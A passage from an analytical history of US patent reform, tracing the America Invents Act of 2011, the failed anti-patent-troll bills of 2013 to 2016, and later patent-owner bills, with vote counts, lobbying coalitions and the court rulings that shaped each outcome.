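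Negotiations continued for another 11 months. In March 2010 six senators announced a revised text, including Kyl, who had introduced rival bills in 2008 and 2009. Most of the changes, listed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Leahy, Sessions, Hatch, Schumer, Kyl, Kaufman Unveil Details Of Patent Reform Agreement* (2010), helped patent owners. The period for challenging a new patent on any ground fell from 12 months to 9. A challenger would have to show a "reasonable likelihood" of winning before the Patent Office opened an inter partes review. After a review, the challenger could not raise in court any argument it reasonably could have raised during the review.

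The text also created "supplemental examination", which let patent owners submit important information they had failed to give the Patent Office. If the office found that the information made no difference, a defendant could not use the omission to have the patent declared unenforceable. Drug makers had wanted relief from this defence, known as inequitable conduct, since the start of the campaign. Technology companies got a longer list of protections against triple damages, including a ban on them in close cases.

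Foley & Lardner (2010) expected the Senate to pass the compromise that spring but noted that the House had not agreed to it. Although the two sides had settled damages to the committee's satisfaction, Senate leaders never scheduled a vote, and the bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2011.

### The Senate removes damages in 2011

Obama called for patent reform in his State of the Union address that January. Leahy's new bill, S. 23, still contained the gatekeeper language. According to IPWatchdog's *The America Invents Act* (2011), a detailed account that leans towards patent owners, many technology companies already opposed the version the Senate committee had approved, because the committee had removed or weakened much of what they wanted.

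On the Senate floor, the sponsors offered an amendment that struck the remaining damages language and the venue clause, and the Senate adopted it 97 to 2. After that, neither coalition had much reason to hold up the bill over damages. IPWatchdog credits lobbying by patent owners for the change, and it probably mattered. But the Federal Circuit had decided *Uniloc* only two months earlier, so technology companies were giving up a procedural rule that the court was already starting to enforce.

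Technology companies had also lost their best bargaining chip, first-inventor-to-file, which they had kept tied to damages in 2008. Feinstein now moved to strike it from the bill, with support from Reid, still the majority leader, and passive support from the Coalition for Patent Fairness. The Senate rejected her motion by 87 votes to 13, a margin so wide that nobody could credibly threaten to defeat the bill over that provision. On March 8, S. 23 passed by 95 votes to 5.

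### The House bill and the fight over fees

After Republicans won the House in 2010, Lamar Smith became chairman of its Judiciary Committee. The Senate sponsors asked the House to pass S. 23 unchanged. BIO, the 21st Century coalition and PhRMA, the trade association of the large drug makers, supported the Senate bill partly because they expected any House version to favour technology companies more.

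Smith's bill, H.R. 1249, did favour them more in some ways. As introduced on March 30, it had a lower threshold for starting an inter partes review, encouraged judges to pause suits by firms that made no products, and widened a defence for companies that had used an invention before someone else patented it. But Smith, who had sponsored the 2005 bill that first brought ordinary damages into the campaign, left out apportionment. Fish & Richardson's *House Passes Manager's Amendment to H.R. 1249; Omits Damages* quotes his statement that the bill omitted many litigation issues "because the courts are addressing these issues". The House had insisted on apportionment and the Senate had resisted it, so leaving it out removed the main obstacle to agreement between the chambers.

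The committee then moved the bill closer to the Senate's version. It raised the threshold for inter partes review and dropped the clause on pausing suits. It also rejected, by 14 votes to 17, an amendment from Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, that would have tied the deadline for seeking a review to the court hearing on what the patent covers. The amendment would have helped defendants, who often do not know which challenge to make until a judge has interpreted the patent. The committee approved the bill on April 14 by 32 votes to 3, and both the Coalition for Patent Fairness and the 21st Century coalition endorsed it.

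The next dispute, over the Patent Office's fees, had little to do with either coalition. Applicants and patent owners fund the office through fees, but Congress decides each year how much it may spend, and lawmakers had diverted nearly $1 billion of the fees since 1992. The office had about 700,000 applications waiting. S. 23 included a clause from Tom Coburn, an Oklahoma Republican, that let the office keep and spend everything it collected. Patent owners, technology firms and the administration all wanted it.

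Harold Rogers, chairman of the House Appropriations Committee, and Paul Ryan, chairman of the Budget Committee, opposed Coburn's clause because it would have taken the Patent Office out of the annual spending process their committees controlled. They threatened to stop the bill with a procedural objection. On June 21 Smith agreed to a compromise. If Congress allowed the office to spend $2 billion and the office collected $2.1 billion, the extra $100 million would go into a reserve fund that only the office could use, but it would have to wait for the appropriators to release the money.

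The Innovation Alliance, the American Bar Association and the union of Patent Office employees criticised the deal because Congress could still leave the fee money in the fund. House leaders called the deal an end to fee diversion in the House Judiciary Committee's *Patent Reform Agreement Ends Fee Diversion, Preserves Oversight* (2011). Both sides had a point. The deal barred Congress from spending the money on anything else but did not guarantee that the office would receive it on time. The administration accepted the deal rather than lose the bill.

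The House adopted Smith's package of changes, including the fee compromise, by 283 votes to 140, according to BioCentury's *House passes patent reform bill* (2011). It passed the bill on June 23 by 304 to 117. Intellectual Property Watch's *US Patent Reform Advances Furthest in Congress in 10 Years* (2011) reported that opponents in the House said the bill favoured big business over small inventors or gave the Patent Office too little money for its backlog.

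### The final Senate vote

Leahy and Charles Grassley, who had become the committee's senior Republican, decided that the Senate should pass the House bill unchanged rather than amend it and send it back. Leahy told the Senate that after six years of effort any amendment would kill the bill, because the House would not take it up again. Senators who liked the bill but disliked one clause now had to risk the whole bill to change it.

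Jeff Sessions, an Alabama Republican who supported the bill, tested this on September 8 by moving to strike a clause on how the Patent Office counts the 60 days a drug company has to apply for extra patent time. The Medicines Company and its law firm, WilmerHale, had missed the deadline by the office's count, with hundreds of millions of dollars in drug sales at stake, and had lobbied for years to change the rule. In the Congressional Record's *Leahy-Smith America Invents Act* (2011), Sessions calls the clause a bailout and points out that the House had first voted it down. Grassley replied that a judge had already ruled for the company and that at least three others had since asked the Patent Office for the same treatment, so the clause only made the rule uniform. Sessions's motion failed 47 to 51.

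Coburn offered an amendment to restore his fee clause. Leahy moved to table it and won 50 to 48, which killed the amendment without a direct vote. Two switched votes would have reversed the result and, if Leahy was right that the House would not accept the clause, ended the bill.

The Senate then passed H.R. 1249 by 89 votes to 9. ProPublica's *Senate Vote 129* records 40 Republicans, 47 Democrats and 2 independents in favour, and 6 Republicans and 3 Democrats against. The opponents included Coburn and Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat whose attempt to cut back the special review of business-method patents had just failed by 13 to 85. Obama signed the act on September 16.

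### What each side got

The table compares the law with the 2007 bills, mainly S. 1145 as the Senate committee approved it.

| Provision | 2007 bills | 2011 law | Who gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-inventor-to-file | Adopted, but in the House bill only after other major patent authorities accepted a grace period | Adopted from March 2013, with a one-year grace period for inventors who publish first | Drug makers, manufacturers and other large firms that file abroad; many independent inventors lost |
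| Challenges at the Patent Office | Senate bill: a first window after grant, and later challenges within a year of an accusation of infringement | Post-grant review on any ground for nine months; after that, inter partes review based only on earlier patents and publications, within a year of being sued | Both: owners avoided the broader "second window", and defendants got a faster procedure |
| Damages | Apportionment unless the owner met one of two other tests | No rule on calculating royalties | Patent owners in the statute, defendants in the courts |
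| Venue | Limits on where owners could sue | No general limits, but owners can no longer sue unrelated companies together just because all infringe one patent | Owners kept their choice of court; defendants became more expensive to sue |
| Best mode | Defendants could still use it to attack a patent | Still a duty for applicants, but no longer a ground for cancelling a patent | Patent owners, especially drug makers and manufacturers |
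| Patent Office powers and fees | Broad new power to make rules | Power to set fees that cover costs; Congress still controls spending | Applicants, through a better-funded office; appropriators kept control |

Under first-inventor-to-file, a chemist who makes a new compound in August and applies in November loses to one who makes it independently in September and applies in October. Under the old rule, the August inventor would have won. Large companies can usually file quickly and already had to do so abroad, but small inventors feared that others would file before them. The National Small Business Association, the engineers' society IEEE and the conservative group Eagle Forum all opposed the change.

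Burk, writing for the Cato Institute, argues that the new rule failed in its purpose of matching other countries' law. An American inventor can publish first, block rivals and then file within a year, while in most other countries publishing first ends the right to a patent. Burk is also skeptical of the best mode change, which still requires applicants to disclose the best way they know to carry out the invention but removes nearly every penalty for not doing so.

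Technology companies probably gained most from inter partes review. In June 2011, two weeks before the House vote, the Supreme Court refused in *Microsoft v. i4i* to lower the standard of proof for invalidating a patent in court below "clear and convincing" evidence. Congress let challengers in an inter partes review at the Patent Office win with only a preponderance of the evidence, the standard the FTC had wanted courts to use. Blevins notes that the new procedures later drew criticism and reform proposals, and again divided the same industries.

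### Carve-outs and lobbying

Under the old law, a manufacturer that had secretly used a process for years could be liable for infringement if someone else later invented and patented it. A prior-use defence existed only for business-method patents. The 2011 law extended the defence to patents of every kind, except those on inventions made or owned by universities or their licensing organisations. Like weaker remedies, the wider defence would have cost universities royalties and rarely protected them.

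Universities also benefited from a new "micro-entity" category that cuts many Patent Office fees by 75 percent. It covers small inventors with modest incomes and inventors who work mainly for a university or assign their patents to one. Burk counts the universities' provisions among the "most spectacular giveaways" in the act. Even so, IPWatchdog lists a group of universities among the bill's remaining opponents after the House committee vote.

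Banks got a special procedure for challenging business-method patents. The Senate committee's 2007 bill would have shielded them only from damages over certain check-imaging patents. Under the 2011 law, any company sued or accused of infringing a patent on data processing for a financial product could ask the Patent Office to review the patent, whatever its age. Patents on "technological inventions" were exempt. The company could also ask the court to pause the suit during the review, and could appeal at once if the judge refused. Congress limited the programme to eight years. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Data Treasury Corporation* shows that Data Treasury, which had sued many banks over check imaging, lobbied on every major patent bill from 2007 to 2011, but the company could not stop the programme.

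The banks had far more lobbyists. *Intense lobbying surrounding AIA highlights importance of changes to US patent system* (2011), a Chimerabio blog post, summarises a study by First Street Research Group, which studies influence in Washington. The group counted about 300 organisations that lobbied on the act, employing more than 1,000 lobbyists, including 11 former members of Congress. The post lists the Independent Community Bankers of America and the securities industry's trade association as having the most lobbyists, followed by AT&T, Yahoo, Hewlett-Packard and Research in Motion.

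The study's best-known figure, more than $400 million, covers everything those organisations spent on lobbying in 2011, including on taxes, telecoms and banking rules, so they certainly spent less on the patent bill. The figure also cannot cover the whole year, because the post appeared in mid-December. The number of lobbyists is a better measure of lobbying on the patent bill itself, though it counts someone who mentioned the bill in one meeting the same as someone who worked on it for months.

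### Why the bill passed in 2011

Burk's explanation, that the courts had already settled the disputed points, is close to the reason Smith gave for leaving out damages, but the dates support only part of it. By August 2007 the Supreme Court had decided *eBay* and *KSR* and the Federal Circuit had decided *Seagate*, yet the Senate bill collapsed the following April. The gatekeeper compromise came five months before *Lucent*, so the damages rulings cannot explain why Leahy gave up apportionment. They do help explain why technology companies tolerated a law with no damages rule in 2011 after refusing such a law in 2008.

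Courts had also helped the patent-owner side. In *Therasense* (May 2011), the Federal Circuit sharply narrowed the inequitable conduct defence.

The two industries traded concessions, mostly over procedures. The 2011 law enacted a version of the bargain Griswold had offered in 2007, in which patent owners got the best mode change and supplemental examination and defendants got inter partes review. But the technology companies gave way on damages. The Innovation Alliance never endorsed the bill, and after the House vote it complained that the bill would not permanently end fee diversion, according to Zuhn (2011), in *House Passes H.R. 1249*.

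The bill passed in 2011 partly because the House Judiciary Committee had a new chairman. Leahy had pushed similar bills in three Congresses, so his persistence does not explain the timing. John Conyers, who led the House committee until 2011, had sponsored a companion bill in 2009 that never reached the floor. By April 2011 he was voting against the bill sponsored by his successor, Smith, and trying to remove first-inventor-to-file from it. Smith was willing to drop apportionment, accept a poor deal on fees and move quickly. He probably could not have kept the technology companies' support without the court rulings, but the rulings alone would not have got the bill through a committee whose chairman did not want it.

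The administration's support also mattered, but it was not enough on its own. The Bush administration had opposed the 2007 House bill over apportionment. The Department of Commerce's *Leahy-Smith America Invents Act (AIA)*, by contrast, describes patent reform as a major priority since Obama took office. Yet the bill did not pass in 2009 or 2010, when Obama's party controlled both chambers. The White House had its clearest effect in June 2011, when it backed Smith's fee deal against the wishes of most groups that wanted the bill.

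## 2013–2016: Why the bills against patent trolls failed

The America Invents Act did little to lower the cost of defending a patent suit. Congress had considered easier fee shifting and an automatic pause for suits against a manufacturer's customers but adopted neither, according to Johnson's testimony for the Coalition for 21st Century Patent Reform (*Prepared Statement of Philip S. Johnson*, 2013). Both ideas returned in 2013 in bills against patent trolls. Technology companies now had retailers, restaurants and banks on their side, and the House passed its bill by 325 votes to 91. The Senate dropped its version on May 21, 2014. Two more bills cleared committee in 2015, but neither got a floor vote.

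### Why shops, hotels and banks joined

Patent trolls sell no products, so a company they sue cannot sue them back for infringement. They also have few documents to hand over in a lawsuit. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, put the average cost of defending a patent suit at $2 million to $5 million in *Senate Judiciary Chairman Pulls Patent Reform Bill* (2014).

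Suppose a troll demands $50,000 from a hotel chain because its guests use a wireless router that the chain bought in a shop. American litigants normally pay their own lawyers even when they win. Fighting the claim would therefore cost the chain at least $2 million, so it saves at least $1.95 million by paying the troll, however weak the patent is.

Technology companies had complained about patent trolls' demands for years, but trolls were increasingly targeting businesses that only used the technology. *Statement of Senator Patrick Leahy* (Leahy, 2014) described credit unions that had received repeated letters demanding payment for using ATMs, and restaurants, hotels and website owners facing suits over products they had bought from a manufacturer. The Main Street Patent Coalition included the National Retail Federation, the National Restaurant Association and the Application Developers Alliance,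 which represents app makers. Macy's and JC Penney had joined the campaign for patent reform by 2015, according to *Patent reform inches onwards but poison pill could kill it* (Roberts, 2015).

In 2007 the patent-defendant coalition had collected signatures from corn growers and a small-town chamber of commerce. Many of the new members had received patent demands or been sued, and almost every member of Congress had similar businesses in their state or district.

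The number of patent suits had risen sharply, but the rise overstated the problem. Johnson cited a PricewaterhouseCoopers study that traced much of the rise to the 2011 act, which had stopped patent owners from suing unrelated companies in a single suit. A troll with twenty targets could once file one suit but now had to file twenty. Johnson was speaking for patent owners, but this point is sound.

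### What the Innovation Act would have changed

Bob Goodlatte, a Virginia Republican who had succeeded Smith as chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, sponsored the Innovation Act, H.R. 3309. Patent owners would have had to explain in their first court filing how each product infringed the patent, and to disclose who had a financial interest in it. The bill would also have delayed most document exchange until the judge had decided what the patent covered. If a troll sued a shop over a product the shop had bought, the case could have been paused while the manufacturer defended the product.

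The most disputed parts of the bills were fee shifting and joinder, which would have let a court collect unpaid legal costs from a losing patent owner's investors or licensors.

The House passed the bill on December 5, 2013, five weeks after the committee's hearing on it. ProPublica's *House Vote 629* records 325 votes in favour (195 Republicans and 130 Democrats) and 91 against (27 Republicans and 64 Democrats). The America Invents Act had won 304 votes in the House. Obama also supported the bill, so most of its backers expected the Senate to pass it too.

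### Why universities feared fee shifting

Judges could already make the loser pay the winner's legal fees in "exceptional" patent cases. But under a test the Federal Circuit set in 2005, the winner had to show by clear and convincing evidence that the suit was both baseless and brought in bad faith, unless the loser had behaved improperly (Congressional Research Service, *Patent Litigation Reform Legislation in the 114th Congress*, 2016). As a result, judges rarely awarded fees.

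The Innovation Act would have reversed the default on legal fees by requiring judges to award them to the winner unless the loser's position and conduct were "reasonably justified in law and fact" or special circumstances made an award unjust.

If courts made every loser pay the winner's legal costs, a university with a 60 percent chance of winning a suit against a large company would have a 40 percent chance of owing the company's costs. If those costs were $3 million, the rule would add an expected $1.2 million to what the university paid its own lawyers.

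The same rule would help the university when it won. If its own lawyers cost $2 million, a 60 percent chance of recovering that money would be worth $1.2 million, so on average the gain and the loss would cancel out. But a university that may bring one such suit in a decade can't rely on averages. If it lost, it would owe $5 million in all instead of $2 million. The company could also increase that risk by hiring more lawyers. If it spent $6 million, the university's expected added cost would double.

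This example overstates the danger of the actual bill, which excused losers who had a reasonable case. If judges excused three out of four losing universities, the expected added cost would be $300,000. But the example's 60 percent chance of winning is generous, since the study Johnson cited found that universities and non-profits won 45 percent of their cases.

In *U.S. Senate Shelves Long-Debated 'Patent Troll' Bill* (Servick, 2014), John Vaughn of the Association of American Universities (AAU) said that universities seldom sued but their start-ups might, and that neither had large legal budgets. The rule, like lower damages, could also reduce licence fees in deals that never went to court.

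### How joinder could reach a university

Fee shifting alone would do little against a troll that put each patent into a separate company with no other assets, because that company might be unable to pay the fees a court ordered. Joinder was meant to solve this problem. If a losing patent owner could not pay, and its only real interest in the patent was suing over it, the court could bring other "interested parties" into the case and make them pay the rest.

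The definition in the House Judiciary Committee's *Innovation Act* (2015) was broad. It covered anyone with a right to enforce or sublicense the patent, and anyone entitled to a share of damages or licensing revenue. Universities often license inventions in return for such a share.

Suppose a university licenses a patent to a start-up for 5 percent of whatever the patent earns. The start-up sues a competitor, loses and owes $3 million, but has only $500,000. If the clause applied, the court could make the university pay the other $2.5 million, even though the university had not decided to sue.

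The bill had safeguards against this. The clause did not apply if the losing company had invented the technology or was doing research in the field, so most university start-ups would be exempt. An interested party could escape the clause by giving up its stake within 30 days of receiving notice. But the universities told the Patent Office, in comments on the AAU's website, that a well-funded defendant had several ways to make a genuine patent owner look like a troll. A university that gave up its stake would also lose the income for which it had licensed the patent.

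Supporters of the bill were unsympathetic. The digital-rights group EFF said universities sometimes fuelled patent trolls. Gary Shapiro, head of the Consumer Electronics Association, argued in a letter reported by TWICE that universities should make sure nobody used taxpayer-funded patents for extortion. Joinder was meant to reach parties such as a university that sold a patent to a troll for a share of the proceeds. The clause had to distinguish that university from one that had licensed a patent to a struggling start-up, even though both would hold a share of the revenue from a patent that someone else had sued over.

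### The alliance of 2014

Universities had opposed parts of the earlier bills mostly on their own. While the Senate was debating its troll bill in 2014, six higher-education associations began working with five groups of patent owners, according to the AAU's *Association-Coalition Patent Letter* (2014). The six were the AAU and associations representing public universities, medical colleges, technology-transfer managers, university research administrators and higher education in general.

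The five patent-owner groups were the Innovation Alliance, BIO, PhRMA, the 21st Century coalition and the Medical Device Manufacturers Association. They and the universities called themselves the "Group of 6", apparently counting the universities as one member, and planned to work closely together in the next Congress.

Universities and drug makers probably both gained from their alliance. Universities gained the support of experienced corporate lobbyists. Drug makers, who were under attack over prices, gained allies with a campus in most congressional districts and no products to sell. But universities cared most about fee shifting and joinder, while it later became clear that drug makers cared more about inter partes review.

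In 2014, patent owners mainly argued that Congress should wait. On February 11, more than 150 businesses, universities and unions signed an Innovation Alliance letter to the Senate (New, 2014, *Biopharma Industries, Others Urge Caution In US Patent Reform*). They pointed out that the America Invents Act had been fully in force for less than a year. On May 20, university groups and BIO wrote to the Senate Judiciary Committee asking it not to support the new bill. Leahy withdrew the bill the next day.

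### Three accounts of the Senate bill's failure

Leahy and Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, had introduced the Patent Transparency and Improvements Act, S. 1720, in November 2013. It dealt with deceptive demand letters, hidden ownership and suits against customers, but left out fee shifting and joinder. John Cornyn of Texas and Grassley, the committee's senior Republican, wanted fee shifting, and Hatch wanted a way to collect from shell companies. Leahy negotiated over both, and the bill lost some of its early Democratic support as he tried to include them, Tummarello (2014) reported in *Patent reform bill dealt fatal blow in Senate*.

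Leahy postponed the committee's vote several times that spring before taking the bill off the agenda on May 21, the day before the next scheduled vote. He blamed competing companies on both sides, which he said had refused to agree on a way to fight trolls without burdening the companies and universities that relied on patents. He offered to return to the bill that year if the two sides could agree on something narrower.

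Other accounts blamed Reid. A person familiar with the negotiations told Tummarello that the majority leader had refused to bring the bill to the floor because drug makers and trial lawyers objected to it. *Patent Troll Bill Shelved Over Industry Fighting* (Schatz, 2014) cites people close to the talks who said the same, and reports that Reid's spokesman did not respond to a request for comment. Leahy later said he was "furious" that Reid and a few others would not let the bill come to the floor, in an interview quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Leahy blames Reid — and trial lawyers — for failure of patent reform bill*.

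Supporters of the bill complained that they had been close to a deal. Ken Glueck, a lobbyist for the software company Oracle, called the legislation a "fully negotiated bill" in Managing IP's *The prospects for patent reform after Leahy bill pulled*. Technology companies had already made a large concession by dropping their demand to expand the special review of business-method patents. EFF blamed Leahy, saying he had stepped in just as Cornyn and Chuck Schumer, a New York Democrat, were about to release a compromise.

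Todd Dickinson, who led the American Intellectual Property Law Association, doubted that everyone supported the bill. His group had never seen the final text, and he thought the bill had "too many moving parts". Leahy's staff were still working on the language the night before he withdrew the bill. The negotiating senators may well have been close to agreement, but the universities and biotech companies were not.

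These accounts are largely compatible. Leahy's interview is good evidence that Reid refused to give the bill floor time. The continuing dispute among the industries made refusing easier, because Reid would have had to spend floor time on a bill that divided his party. EFF may also have been partly right about Leahy. In 2015 Leahy said he would not have written the next bill's litigation provisions himself, although he supported the compromise.

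### What the trial lawyers wanted

Trial lawyers had not played a visible part in the earlier patent fights. Many of them work for a share of the winnings, so their clients can sue without paying in advance. Fee shifting would make those clients liable for the other side's costs if they lost. Lawyers who never handled patents also had reason to worry that Congress would later apply the rule to injury or consumer cases. *Statement of Senator Patrick Leahy* (Leahy, 2015) addressed this fear a year later, warning against treating the patent bill as permission to limit workers' and consumers' access to the courts.

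Their influence on Reid is harder to establish. Newmyer (2014), in *Patent reform sputters*, reported that Reid had received $3.7 million in campaign contributions from the legal community over five years, ten times what he had received from technology companies. That total covers the whole profession, including lawyers who defend companies, and donors often support politicians who already agree with them. Drug makers were also lobbying against the bill, so the contributions do not show which group influenced Reid more.

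Events in 2015 are better evidence, because Republicans had won control of the Senate in November 2014. Reid no longer controlled floor time, and Grassley had taken over the Judiciary Committee. If Reid and the trial lawyers had been the only serious obstacles, the bill should have passed.

### The two bills of 2015

Goodlatte reintroduced the Innovation Act as H.R. 9 on February 5, 2015, almost unchanged. Nineteen days later, 144 universities wrote to the House and Senate Judiciary Committees, objecting mainly to fee shifting and joinder. In April, Grassley, Leahy and five other senators introduced the PATENT Act, S. 1137. They had tried to address the universities' objections, and the Senate committee's later changes went further in doing so.

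The table compares the bills as the two committees approved them.

| Issue | H.R. 9 | PATENT Act |
|---|---|---|
| Fee shifting | The loser pays unless its case was reasonably justified or an award would be unjust | The loser pays only if the winner shows that the loser's position or conduct was not objectively reasonable |
| Collecting from investors and licensors | Allowed, with an exception for some university licensing organisations | Allowed, but universities and their licensing organisations are exempt |
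| Limits on where owners can sue | Yes | No |
| Inter partes review | The Patent Office must interpret patents as courts do; tighter limits on who may file | The Patent Office must interpret patents as courts do; other protections for patent owners |
| Exemption of drug patents from inter partes review | No | No, but Leahy promised further talks |

The Senate committee approved the PATENT Act by 16 votes to 4 on June 4. A week later, the House committee rejected, by 10 votes to 22, an amendment to H.R. 9 that would have put the burden of proof on the party asking for fees, as the Senate bill did. It then approved H.R. 9 by 24 to 8.

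Universities opposed H.R. 9 but preferred the direction of the Senate bill, according to a statement in the House Judiciary Committee Democrats' *Letters and Statements from Groups Opposed to H.R. 9* (2015). Other opponents in the collection included venture capitalists, the National Small Business Association and the conservative Eagle Forum. The American Conservative Union, which rates members of Congress on their votes, warned that it would count a vote for H.R. 9 against them. Conservative opposition mattered because Republicans held the House majority and had supplied 195 of the votes for Goodlatte's bill in 2013.

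### Drug makers ask for an exemption

By 2015 the main dispute had moved from the courts to inter partes review at the Patent Office. Kevin Rhodes, 3M's chief patent lawyer, testified for the 21st Century coalition that the office had expected about 460 petitions a year but received 1,310 in fiscal year 2014 (*Statement of Kevin H. Rhodes*, 2015). He accepted the PATENT Act's compromises on litigation but said the committee should not approve the bill until it also made the office's procedures fairer to patent owners.

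Drug companies also complained that makers of generic drugs could now challenge brand-name patents in court and through inter partes review at the same time. A 1984 law, usually called Hatch-Waxman after its sponsors, sets out how the court challenges work. When the brand-name company sues, the Food and Drug Administration normally has to wait 30 months before approving the generic. Inter partes review took 15 to 18 months and was easier for challengers to win than a court case.

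The hedge-fund manager Kyle Bass made the issue more urgent by challenging drug patents while betting that their owners' shares would fall. By September 2015 his group had challenged more than 20 patents, according to Word & Brown's *Drug-Industry Rule Would Raise Medicare Costs* (2015). The Patent Office declined to review the first patents it considered, but drug companies argued that a challenge alone could hurt their share prices.

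PhRMA and BIO asked Congress to exempt their patents from inter partes review altogether. PhRMA (2015) opposed H.R. 9 because it had no such exemption, announcing its position the day the House committee approved the bill. It also objected to the new limits on where patent owners could sue. BIO did not oppose the PATENT Act in the Senate committee, in return for a promise of more talks before the floor vote.

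PhRMA's one good argument for an exemption from Patent Office review was consistency, since H.R. 9 already exempted Hatch-Waxman suits from several of its new court rules. But the exemption would have removed a cheap way to cancel weak patents on expensive drugs. Insurers, the retirees' organisation AARP and the generic drug maker Mylan opposed it.

Representative Mimi Walters, a California Republican, offered the biopharma exemption as an amendment in the House committee but withdrew it when Goodlatte objected. BioWorld's *House committee shoots down IPR carve-out for biopharma* describes worries about drug prices and trade agreements. An exemption for one industry could have been challenged under the TRIPS Agreement.

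### A $1.3 billion obstacle

In July 2015 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) told Senate staff that the exemption would increase federal spending by $1.3 billion over ten years, because some generic drugs would reach the market later. The CBO gave this preliminary estimate orally and did not publish it. BIO disputed it, saying inter partes review was unlikely to speed up the approval of generics. If BIO was right, the exemption would have cost the government little, but generic companies would also have had less to gain from using the procedure to get around the 1984 law, as BIO accused them of doing.

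The sum was small beside a Medicare programme that spent more than $600 billion a year, but large for a patent bill. The CBO had estimated that H.R. 9 would cost $3 million over five years, and because the bill did not affect benefit programmes, its sponsors did not have to find savings under the budget rules. If they had added the exemption, they would have had to find more than a billion dollars elsewhere.

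The Pink Sheet's *Pharma's Preferred Patent Reforms May Be Too Expensive* reported that Schumer told a BIO conference he supported the exemption, but that Congress would first have to find $1.2 billion. If it could not, the industry might have to settle for changes to the procedure. The exemption had support in the House, where 79 members had asked their leaders for it in July 2015. But Goodlatte had rejected it before the CBO estimated its cost, so he would presumably have resisted it even if it had cost nothing.

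Technology companies also had reason to resist. They regarded inter partes review as one of their main gains from 2011, and the PATENT Act would have weakened it even without the exemption. Krish Gupta, a lawyer at the data-storage company EMC, told Roberts that the Senate's changes would make a review so similar to a full lawsuit that companies would have no incentive to use it. A person familiar with the bill said that technology companies and retailers might prefer no bill to one that took away as much as it gave. In 2007 a failed bill would only have delayed the changes technology companies were asking for, but by 2015 some of them could lose more if a bill passed than if it failed.

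The House planned to vote on H.R. 9 in July 2015 but postponed the vote until September at the earliest. BioCentury's *Vote delayed on House patent bill* (2015) attributes the delay to disputes over the exemption and other provisions. In February 2016 both bills were still waiting for floor time, and both lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2017.

### What the courts gave defendants

As in 2011, the Supreme Court settled some of the questions Congress was arguing about. In *Octane Fitness v. Icon* (April 2014), it unanimously threw out the Federal Circuit's strict test for fee shifting. Judges could now award fees in any case that stood out because of a weak legal position or unreasonable conduct, and the winner had to prove this only by a preponderance of the evidence. In a companion case, *Highmark*, the Court told appeals judges to defer to the trial judge's decision.

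Patent owners cited these cases as a reason for delay even before the Court decided them. Johnson had supported a modified form of fee shifting, but in December 2013 he advised the Senate to wait for the justices to rule. The rulings came three weeks before Leahy withdrew his bill. In 2015 three Democratic senators introduced a rival bill, the STRONG Patents Act. It had no fee-shifting clause and cited the two decisions as having already made fees easier to recover. Supporters of H.R. 9 replied that judges could still refuse to award fees, that trolls would file before the judges who refused most often, and that a shell company still could not pay.

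The second ruling, *Alice v. CLS Bank*, came in June 2014, a month after the Senate bill failed. The patents in the case covered using a computer as a go-between to ensure that both parties to a financial trade could pay. The Court held that this was an abstract idea, and that running it on an ordinary computer did not make it eligible for a patent. Defendants could now ask a judge to throw out many software and business-method patents near the start of a case, before spending millions on it. The ruling partly made up for the broader business-method review that technology companies had given up in the 2014 negotiations.

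The last of the three decisions dealt with venue. The Eastern District of Texas received more than 40 percent of the country's patent suits in 2015, and H.R. 9 would have limited patent owners' freedom to sue there. In *TC Heartland v. Kraft* (May 2017), the Supreme Court imposed much of that limit without a new statute. It held that, for patent suits, an American company resides only in the state where it is incorporated, so owners could sue it only there or where it had infringed the patent and had a regular place of business. The ruling let a software company with no office in eastern Texas avoid the court there, but a retail chain with a shop in the district could still be sued in it.

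The dates limit how much these rulings can explain. Only *Octane Fitness* came before Leahy's withdrawal, and both committees approved new bills by large margins after *Alice*. *TC Heartland* came after those bills had lapsed, so it helps explain why technology companies did not press as hard for another bill, but not why Congress dropped the earlier ones. The Court also ruled in patent holders' favor in *Halo v. Pulse* (June 2016), which replaced the *Seagate* test and made triple damages easier to win.

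The rulings most helped technology companies, which faced many software suits and had the lawyers to use the new defences. They were much less help to a café or credit union that received a demand letter. No ruling required a troll to reveal its owners, made investors pay a shell company's debts or paused a suit against a customer. A small business that could not afford a lawyer still had good reason to pay $50,000 to avoid a trial.

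## 2017–2026: Patent owners push their own bills, and drug prices become an issue

By mid-2017, technology companies had inter partes review, *Alice* and *TC Heartland*, and they no longer needed much from Congress. Drug makers, universities and licensing firms wanted Congress to restore injunctions, narrow inter partes review and write a new rule on patent eligibility. None of their broad bills has reached the floor of either chamber. Meanwhile, Congress began to treat drug patents as a cause of high prices, so drug makers, the richest members of the patent-owner coalition, were defending their existing patents while asking for stronger ones.

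### The STRONGER Patents Act

Senators Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, and Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the STRONGER Patents Act in June 2017. It grew out of Coons's STRONG Patents Act of 2015. The bill would have allowed only companies that a patent owner had sued or accused of infringement to ask for an inter partes review. Challengers would have needed clear and convincing evidence, as they do in court, instead of a preponderance of the evidence. A challenger who convinced the judges that a patent was 60 percent likely to be invalid would win under the 2011 law but lose under the bill. The bill also presumed that a patent owner who won in court should get an injunction, which would have reversed much of *eBay*.

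Technology companies had given up on damages in 2011 and could fairly see this as going back on the deal.

In April 2018, the Supreme Court ruled against patent owners in *Oil States*, holding by 7 votes to 2 that the Patent Office could cancel patents without a court trial. Later that year, the office helped patent owners when, under a new director, Andrei Iancu, it began to interpret patents in these reviews as courts do. Both of the 2015 bills had contained this change. Coons and Cotton reintroduced their bill in 2019, but it got no further than a subcommittee hearing.

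### 45 witnesses and no bill

Patent owners complained even more about eligibility, which the Supreme Court had narrowed in four cases between 2010 and 2014. *Bilski* and *Alice* concerned financial methods. In *Mayo* (2012), the Court held that a method of adjusting a drug's dose by measuring a chemical in the patient's blood only applied a law of nature. In *Myriad* (2013), it held that a company could not patent a human gene just by isolating it, though it could patent DNA whose sequence it had changed.

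Software companies used *Alice* to end troll suits early, while makers of diagnostic tests lost patents under *Mayo*. But all four rulings interpret the same section of the statute. A bill that reversed them all would help the test makers and also revive many of the software patents that trolls had been asserting.

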